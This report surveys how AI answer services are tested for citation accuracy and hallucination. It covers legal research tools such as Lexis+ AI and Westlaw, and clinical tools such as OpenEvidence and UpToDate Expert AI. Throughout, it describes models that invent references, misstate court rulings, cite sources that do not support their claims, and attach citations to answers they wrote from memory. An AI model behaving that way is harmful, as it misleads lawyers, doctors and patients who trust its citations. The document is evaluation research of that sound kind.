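*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for judging whether a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to the source". In the paper's example, a source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out supports the claim that he was 25 at the time, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be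 tested until the context shows who "he" is and what time is meant. The standard deliberately does not assess whether the source itself is right.

Gao and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test called ALCE. It uses a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, and it produces two scores. Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

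Suppose a service gives the following answer to the German tenant who objected to a notice by email.

| Claim | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Since January 2025, an objection needs only text form | Section 574b | Full |
| An email counts as text form | A court decision and a legal commentary | Full, from each |
| Until the end of 2024, an objection had to be in writing | The old version of section 574b | Full |
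| The landlord must reply within two weeks | Two articles on tenancy law | None; neither mentions such a deadline |
| The tenant objected in time | None | None |

The citations fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Gao and colleagues credit a citation only if its claim has full support, but that rule doesn't change the result here.

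Some researchers combine the two scores into one, called F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 63% in this example. The combined score does not show whether the answer lacks citations or has too many bad ones, problems that need different fixes.

A service can easily raise precision by lowering recall, or the reverse. If it kept only the citations to the two versions of section 574b, precision would rise to 2/2, but recall would fall to 2/5. If it attached ten documents to every claim, those documents might well fully support each claim, making recall 5/5. But if only two of the ten supported each claim, precision would be 10/50, or 20%, and the reader would have many irrelevant documents to open. Gao and colleagues limited excess citations by allowing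 at most three per statement.

Commercial products have differed in the same way. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human graders gave Bing Chat a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 58.7%. NeevaAI, a rival search engine, had lower precision (72.0%) but higher recall (67.6%).

Saxena and colleagues report a larger contrast on a fact-checking dataset. Citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the sources. The 94% and 27% are hard to reconcile because the correctness score is supposed to combine precision with recall, so the direction of the trade-off is probably more reliable than the numbers.

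Both scores can also be high for a useless answer. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. The system got almost perfect citation scores, which is why they score fluency and correctness too. Citing details nobody asked about can also inflate precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the question was how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The response attached five citations to the book's title and the word "novel", and none to the requested fact, three months.

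When an automatic score is used to select answers, it also tends to overstate their quality. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Among the answers that people also graded, this selection raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

### SourceCheckup and medical answers

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford University, measures how well sources support the medical answers that cite them. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes how the system's developers tested five models on 1,200 questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate articles and a Reddit forum. The system split each response into statements, and GPT-4 judged whether the sources supported them. GPT-4's judgments agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed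 with each other.

Four of the five models invented a significant proportion of their web addresses. GPT-4 with web search largely avoided this, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. In one case it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited page was real and on the right topic, but it discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it.

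The scoring was generous in one respect, because a statement passed if any source in the response supported it, even one attached to a different sentence. The figures come from a preprint and cover models that are now more than two years old. UpToDate supplied topics for some of the questions, but the model searched the open web for answers, so the results do not show how well UpToDate's own AI service performs.

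### Partial support

The defibrillator source matched the claim only in topic. Many other citations support most of a sentence but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They instructed each model to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation, and another model judged whether the quotation alone supported the claim.

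In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counseling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation attached to this advice covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time, so a doctor could not use it to check when to begin.

The table shows the share of each model's claims that its quotations supported. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence the judge found elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had read.

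| Model | At least partial support | Full support | Full support, including evidence the model had read but not quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

The five models are almost tied if partial support counts as a yes, but GPT-5 mini scores more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5 if it counts as a no. If a report gives only one of these figures, the choice of figure could greatly change what a buyer concludes.

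The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. The models had usually read it but failed to quote it. Claude Opus 5 scored below GPT-5.4 partly because it writes more long sentences, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Telling the models to support every point of a sentence improved most of their scores but did not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions to be answerable from the guidelines, so the results may be worse where the evidence is missing.

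Unsupported details were by far the most common problem, but a claim can also go beyond its source by turning "should" into "must", extending advice for diabetic patients to everyone, or presenting an association as a cause. With yes-or-no scoring, each of these counts either as full support or as no support, the same as a citation to an unrelated document.

Studies differ in how they count partial support. *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of software that writes scientific surveys, combines full and partial support into one "supported" rate. The automatic test of Gao and colleagues can give partial support no credit. If document A supports both facts in a sentence and document B supports only one, the test counts B as irrelevant, because B cannot support the whole sentence and the sentence does not need it. Human graders would usually give B some credit, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that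 their test can therefore understate precision.

Reporting degrees of support separately avoids having to decide whether partial support counts as support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), from a long-running series of search evaluations, distinguishes full support, partial support and no support. For law, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels. These also separate a source that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't address it, and mark points on which legal authorities conflict.

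Graders still need judgment when they have more labels to choose from. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI grader agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI grader accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed much more closely with two human graders, but both had helped write the study and they checked only 70 cases.

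### Did the model use the source?

A model can write a claim from memory and cite a document that fully supports it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the claim and also influenced the model when it wrote the claim. Citations that software adds afterwards fail this standard by design, and those the model writes along with the text may or may not meet it.

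Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They pasted short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", into other documents and asked the questions again. When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document for it 12% of the time. When the phrase was in a document that had seemed relevant but that the model had not cited before, it cited that document 57% of the time.

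That suggests the model often attached citations by matching words. It does not show that 57% of its ordinary citations were post-rationalized, although the abstract can be read that way. The test also depends on the added phrase not changing how the model reached its answer, which Wallat and colleagues say they could not verify.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gave the false version had used the passages, while one that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

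The rate depends on the size of the change. For the largest model, with about 14 billion parameters, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when the date was more than a century off. That model also noticed the manipulation and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. Abbas and colleagues could not test commercial models, which are probably much larger, because the method needs data that the models' makers do not release.

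They also found that standard software for checking whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish claims made from memory from those based on the passages. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with its answer. That explanation makes sense in ordinary use, where the document does support the claim. In the experiment, however, the edited passage gave a different date from the answer, which a careful reader would have caught, so the checking software is partly at fault.

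For many purposes it may not matter where a claim came from. Lawyers often know a rule before they look for a case to cite, and the case supports the rule just as well. Wallat and colleagues argue that the origin matters more in law and medicine, where sources are complex and a reader may be unable to tell whether one supports a claim without reading it closely. The risk is greatest when the documents conflict. A model that starts from its own answer can cite an old case that supports it and omit the newer one that changed the law.

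## How often do legal research services mislead their users?

Magesh and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, ran the best test so far in the spring of 2024 and published it in 2025. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have since replaced these products, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the new ones.

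### How the test worked

The researchers used 202 questions of four types.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | If a state court explains why it denied relief but does not mention federal law, has it decided the prisoner's federal claim? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
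| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

Forty questions came word for word from a public set of legal AI tests and a bar exam course. The researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions in March 2024, before testing the services, so that they could not pick questions the services got wrong. Two errors described earlier, Lexis+ AI's answer on abortion regulations and Ask Practical Law AI's on Justice Ginsburg, came from a trial run and do not count toward the results.

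The researchers pasted each question into a new chat and saved the whole answer. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without a database. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which made its answers easier to compare but may have made it less likely to express uncertainty.

They graded every answer by hand, and a grader who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on 85% of a sample. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and grounded, and otherwise labeled it incomplete or hallucinated under the scheme described earlier.

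### The first version left out Westlaw's main service

In the researchers' first results, released in May 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI only 18%. But Ask Practical Law AI searches a collection of guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters' real competitor to Lexis+ AI was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and the company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to it.

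Critics called the comparison unfair, LawNext reported. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for searching primary law and "would understandably not perform well" at it. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the Ginsburg question to Westlaw's main service, which correctly replied that she had not dissented. LawNext also noticed that the researchers had quoted Dahn's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he meant the service they had not tested. In the same interview, Dahn said that the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute once the model had the retrieved documents, which is a much narrower claim than the one the researchers were testing.

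The criticism was fair, though Thomson Reuters had helped cause the problem by refusing access. Magesh and colleagues also point out that the company marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas".

LexisNexis published a promotional article, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, highlighting that its service was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's. But Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination. He said that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that a new version released in late April had fixed many of the problems they described.

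Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers put the same questions to Westlaw between May 23 and 27.

### Results with Westlaw included

The table gives the final results. The fourth column, calculated from the first three, leaves out incomplete answers.

| Service | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
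| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% | 175 words |

In the new results, Thomson Reuters's main service was accurate more often than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often.

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three services. However, it also answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters services, whose direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of those two services' advantage over a general chatbot therefore came from not answering. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, hallucinated less than half as often as the other two services when it gave a complete answer.

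The services also gave some very good answers. When one question wrongly assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims, Lexis+ AI corrected the mistake and cited the amended statute. Westlaw correctly explained that the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid test for whether an invention is obvious. Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions about a particular place or time, but they were also high for general research, so a few unusual questions do not explain the results.

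### How the services misread cases

Westlaw's mistake about *Robers*, the fraudulent loan case, was one of several in which an answer gave the opposite of a court's ruling. Another answer stated that a federal policy on "fleeting expletives" in broadcasts was arbitrary, when the Supreme Court had ruled that it was not. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeals court reversed a finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable. Westlaw's answer cited the case as an example of how such a ban might be unenforceable.

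It is easy for a model to misstate the outcome of an appeal. An opinion that reverses a lower court usually describes that court's decision first, so the text contains both conclusions. If the model reports the lower court's conclusion as the outcome, the summary will be wrong, even though it is fluent and specific and links to the right case.

The services also confused the parties' arguments with the court's ruling. One Westlaw answer said a federal appeals court had recognized that a statute on supervised release from prison was unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, but the court had rejected the argument.

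Some answers ignored the hierarchy of courts. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. A state court cannot do this, and the Nebraska court had not cited the decision. Another answer attributed a ruling to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, but the ruling came from a panel of that court, and a larger group of its judges had overruled the panel.

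Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about car searches. It described an older California case, *Arturo D.*, as allowing police to search a car for a driver's documents, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer could catch the error by reading *Lopez*, but not by only checking that the case was real and still in force.

Magesh and colleagues noticed that several Westlaw answers stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any to a case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the safeguard left the bad law in the answer and removed the user's easiest way of discovering the error.

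Legal research services can also misread edited secondary sources. One question put to Ask Practical Law AI was when people can sue the US government over deliberate wrongdoing by federal officers. The answer limited such suits to wrongdoing during a search, seizure or arrest, but the article it cited explicitly rejects that limit.

### Long answers and a small collection

Magesh and colleagues partly attribute Westlaw's high hallucination rate to its long answers. They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, so an answer with more claims is more likely to be counted as one. Longer answers also take longer to check.

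A rough calculation suggests that answer length explains only part of the difference. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words instead of 219, with the same rate of errors per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%, still below Westlaw's 33%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, yet almost half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

Newer research shows how much the hallucination rate depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight experimental systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and counted it as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. The table shows results for two of the systems on the data protection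 questions.

| Model | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral, an older open model | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

The two systems look equally unreliable when judged by whole answers, but GPT-5's individual claims were about three times as reliable. The systems also used different search methods, so the comparison is not purely between models. With the other search method, GPT-5 hallucinated in 36.2% of its answers to the same questions.

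Across the eight systems and two bodies of law, 8% to 48% of answers contained a hallucination. Das and colleagues also found high rates on false-premise questions that legal experts had written, even though the commercial services had been most accurate on this type. The eight systems were research prototypes, some with small or old models, so the range is weak evidence of what a Westlaw or Lexis subscriber would see today.

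Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions because it searched only articles and other resources by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw also had cases, statutes and regulations, which in principle were enough to answer every question in the test. A service restricted to articles should decline to answer when no article covers a point. Declining makes the service less useful, but it is much safer than confidently giving a wrong answer.

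### Why Thomson Reuters reported 90% accuracy

Thomson Reuters put Westlaw's accuracy at about 90% in its own trials, compared with 42% in the Stanford test. Different definitions of accuracy can explain some of the gap. If every incomplete answer counted as accurate, Westlaw's score would rise to 67%. To reach 90%, about 70% of the hallucinated answers would have to count as accurate too. Some might if graders overlooked bad citations, but so many seems unlikely.

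The choice of questions probably matters too. Thomson Reuters objected that customers rarely ask some of these types of question. Magesh and colleagues reply that they deliberately wrote hard questions because lawyers most need research when the law is unsettled, varies by place or has recently changed. They wanted to test vendors' claims that retrieval had solved hallucination, and they do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use.

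That defense is reasonable, so the 33% isn't a reliable estimate of how often a typical Westlaw answer was wrong. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. Dahn conceded that the services could be more explicit about their limitations.

### What has replaced these products

LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Both have changed since. The ABA Journal describes a rebuilt CoCounsel Legal, then in a trial release, that uses Anthropic's software for AI agents to plan and carry out research in several steps. LexisNexis has been adding an Anthropic legal plug-in to Protégé. The 2024 results therefore describe earlier products, and they could overstate or understate how often the current services mislead users.

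Researchers still cite these figures because they have little else. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) gives the 17% to 33% range for commercial legal research tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of evidence on legal AI, observes that independent evaluations each cover a different task and appear slowly, while the products change quickly. No independently measured hallucination rate appears to have been published for CoCounsel Legal, its Deep Research feature, or Protégé's answers to general research questions.

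### A test of fifty-state surveys

The closest thing to a successor is a narrower test from Stanford. Lawyers often need to know which states have a particular rule, and both companies sell AI tools that they say can survey all fifty states in minutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey tool in Lexis+ AI's Protégé on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. They took the correct answers from a table that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

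They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. It splits a legal code according to the code's own structure and attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision before a model processes the text. The figures for standard RAG come from an earlier study.

| System | Correct answers | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
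| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%, so neither commercial tool did much better than that.

The two tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tended to report that a law existed wherever it found something on the topic. One question was whether a state can deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw's tool answered yes and cited provisions on recovering food stamp payments and on child support, neither of which allows the deduction. Of the tool's 21 "yes" answers to this question that appeared wrong, 20 were wrong.

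Lexis+ AI missed 23 of the 38 states that the Labor Department listed as having an alternative way of calculating a worker's eligibility. A lawyer can discover a false "yes" by reading the cited statute, but an omitted state comes with no citation to check.

The answers also depended on how many states the user asked about. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI twice, once for all states and once for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy was 66% for all states at once but 83% for three at a time. Westlaw's tool answered yes every time, so its answers never changed, but seven of them should have been no.

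The comparison has some weaknesses. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000. STARA took more than three hours to survey fifty states on one question, far longer than the commercial tools. Its makers were also among the judges.

The official table was also wrong in places. STARA reported 181 laws that were not in it, and 135 of them were real. With those corrections, STARA's accuracy rises to 92%. The researchers did not check all of the vendors' answers this way. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct. If that share held across all questions, Westlaw's score would rise by about four percentage points. Lexis+ AI's score might fall, since every law that both it and the Labor Department had missed would become a new error.

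Services built on licensed legal databases still made serious errors on this task, including products released after the Stanford and Yale test. The results do not show whether the services had improved since 2024, because the later test covered one area of law, used yes-or-no questions and did not score citations systematically.

### Smaller tests and reports from users

LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a much smaller comparison, in which three law librarians in California put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI. They judged the answers on six factors, including accuracy, depth and the sources cited.

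All three services correctly gave ten days as the time limit for one kind of appeal. Their answers differed on whether employees can sue under a new California law on leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue, while Vincent AI found one, partly based on a regulation the others had missed. The librarians did not say which answer was better.

The third question was about class action appeals in California. All three services named the right legal standard, but Lexis+ AI left out a rule that some appeals must be filed immediately. A lawyer who relied on that answer could miss the deadline. The Stanford scheme would still count a true but partial answer like this one as correct. Three questions are far too few to calculate an error rate, and the librarians did not calculate one.

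In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI services whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. An answer might describe a split among the state's courts, but the defender often found that the cited case did not support the claim.

Other evaluations do not fill the main gap. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, included an earlier version of CoCounsel in a study of tasks such as summarizing documents. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from that study. At least one major vendor took part in Vals AI's later comparison of legal research services with ChatGPT but kept its results private, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published*.

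Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench, which contains hundreds of tasks written by lawyers, each with a model answer (Thomson Reuters, 2026). More than 100 legal experts have contributed, making it a far larger effort than any by an academic group. The tasks probably resemble customers' work more closely than bar exam questions do. But the company selects the tasks and sets the standard for its own product, so the results cannot replace an independent test.

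Court records show that errors still reach judges. LLRX reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations attributed to real cases in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. An error rate cannot be calculated from such cases, because nobody counts the correct answers or the mistakes that lawyers caught before filing.

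## What do tests of clinical reference services show?

In the Stanford and Yale test, researchers graded each legal answer together with its citations. Researchers who test clinical services usually grade one or the other. Some confirm that the cited papers exist, and others ask doctors which answer is better, but few check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Most of this work concerns OpenEvidence, which American doctors can use for free. There is much less independent evidence about UpToDate Expert AI.

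### Where the answers come from

OpenEvidence searches medical research and cites individual papers. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says the company started with freely available US government material, such as Food and Drug Administration publications, and later began licensing journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to a review titled *OpenEvidence*.

UpToDate Expert AI, which uses only UpToDate's own articles, puts links beside individual statements and shows the supporting article in a side panel, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*.

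OpenEvidence cites studies, so a doctor who follows a citation has to work out what the study found and for which patients. UpToDate links to summaries in which editors have already done this. Its model therefore has less to interpret, but following the link won't reveal a mistake the editors made.

### The cited papers exist

OpenEvidence has done very well in tests at avoiding fabricated sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standardized prompts and checked all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed no fabrications and found attribution errors in three abstracts. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, OpenEvidence was the only one of six AI tools that invented no articles, while ChatGPT invented 125 of its 177 citations (71%). ChatGPT's rate is far higher than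 those Rao and colleagues measured in newer systems with web search, so OpenEvidence's lead over other AI tools has probably narrowed.

Lotan and colleagues say they did not assess the harder question of whether the references support OpenEvidence's clinical claims. The service returned about 33 references per prompt, which is why few doctors will do that checking in the middle of a shift.

*Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a test on eye surgery topics, went a little further by scoring whether citations were relevant as well as real. OpenEvidence again came first. But a relevant source may not support the claim it is cited for, as the defibrillator page in the SourceCheckup study showed.

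### Real papers and wrong advice

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked at how OpenEvidence summarizes the research it finds. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) highlights two errors. OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage with a summary of research that did not apply.

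A doctor or pharmacist could catch the first error by looking up the dose elsewhere. The second is harder to notice, like the misgrounded answers that Magesh and colleagues found in law.

The paper was out by June 2026, and the school publicized it in September. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a group of Wisconsin health librarians, describes it as a review of earlier research on OpenEvidence combined with specific queries about drug treatment. The note adds that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in summarizing sources. The two examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

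In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), one physician reviewer commented that OpenEvidence showed promise on direct questions but sometimes used incorrect data and drew inappropriate conclusions. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies from 2024 to 2026, also found errors of interpretation despite accurate citations. The service did best on questions that guidelines cover and was less consistent on complex cases. The review calls the evidence thin for a service that, by the company's count, about 400,000 US physicians consult daily.

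A small study from China shows that an AI system's citations can be a poor guide to the safety of its advice. In April 2025, Kang, Yuan and colleagues asked five AI systems ten questions on behalf of parents whose sons needed surgery for a genital birth defect (*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 2026). Every OpenEvidence citation was verifiable, whereas DeepSeek invented a third of its citations. Eight clinicians then judged the safety of the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave nine "severe" flags in total, five of them to OpenEvidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best safety record, though 85% of its references referred only to unspecified guidelines.

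The ranking is weak evidence because the nine flags applied to only five answers, OpenEvidence is meant for doctors rather than parents, and the systems are well over a year old. Still, the result shows that an answer with verified references can't be assumed to give safe advice.

Doctors' ratings of whole answers look better. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's results as completely or almost entirely accurate, and 75% as good on argument and evidence. The clinicians were the study's authors. Searches from the United States matched treatment guidelines better than those from elsewhere, so American results may not apply to hospitals abroad.

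### General models outscored both services

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. The general models did better on all three tests. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the argument that followed.

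The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with scoring criteria. The table shows the scores reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
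|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence did, so the exam hardly distinguishes them. The gap between them on HealthBench is much larger.

Peer reviewers pointed out that the questions and answers in both tests are public, so the general models may have learned them in training. They also worried that the panel of three AI models that assessed the answers would favor general models. In response, the researchers added a third test with 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of ChatGPT.

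Twelve physicians graded this third set. Three of them rated each answer on clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm, without knowing which system had written it. None of these criteria covered citations. The general models scored clearly higher than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which scored about as well as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

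### Which objections reach the physicians' ratings?

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and wanted a public apology, alleging contaminated tests and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house system, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. Spichak notes that the researchers had first submitted the paper on December 1, 2025. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital required.

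UpToDate objected to a small sample that nobody could reproduce and to the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for the right answer. The researchers had released their grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of 100. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, added that AI graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

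These objections do not all apply to the same results.

| Objection | MedQA and HealthBench scores | Physicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General models may have seen the questions | Applies | Does not apply; the questions were private |
| AI graders favor similar models | Applies | Does not apply; people graded the answers |
| OpenAI created the test | Applies to HealthBench | Does not apply |
| Outsiders cannot inspect all the questions | Does not apply | Applies |
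| No agreed standard for a right answer | Weak for MedQA, which has an answer key | Applies |
| The researchers' hospital was building a rival system | Limited, since others wrote the questions | Applies to the choice of questions; hiding the systems' names protects the grading |

The company complained most about contamination, which is a good reason to discount the exam scores but does not explain the physicians' ratings. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found those ratings the most convincing part of the study.

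The ratings have other weaknesses. Ghassemi expected general models to have an advantage under this kind of grading because they write more fluently. The questions also came from doctors who had chosen to ask ChatGPT, and people learn to ask a tool the questions it answers well. The ratings are decent evidence that, for questions like theirs, physicians at one hospital would prefer a general model's answers, but they don't show which system's citations are sounder.

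### The opposite result, with the company's help

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Their preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), followed in less than two weeks. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The researchers showed physicians in the matching specialty two unnamed answers at a time and asked which was better. This time OpenEvidence beat all three general models. The NYU team had also tested one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had tested older versions of the other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

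The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and called the rest about equal, so the win difference was 30.3 percentage points. The table gives OpenEvidence's average win difference against all three models. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the others also saw the citations.

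| Question to the physician | Text only | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more accurate? | +24.7 | +35.7 |
| Which is more useful for care? | +29.6 | +46.2 |
| Which has more authoritative sources? | +38.8 | +59.3 |
| Which is more complete? | +30.9 | +51.6 |
| Which is easier to verify? | +26.2 | +59.7 |

The "text only" physicians judged the quality of sources they could not see. They may have relied on mentions of guidelines and trials in the text, but they could not have checked the citations.

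Physicians who saw the citations had little time to read the cited papers. Across the whole study, the median comparison took 127 seconds, during which a physician had to read two answers and make five judgments. Rating an answer "easier to verify" also doesn't show that anyone verified it and found it correct. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points larger among physicians who saw citations, although the text was the same. This may be due to chance, since the groups were small and contained different people. Citations can also reveal which system wrote an answer, which is why Feng and colleagues made the text-only results their primary ones. Or a list of journal references may simply make an answer look more accurate.

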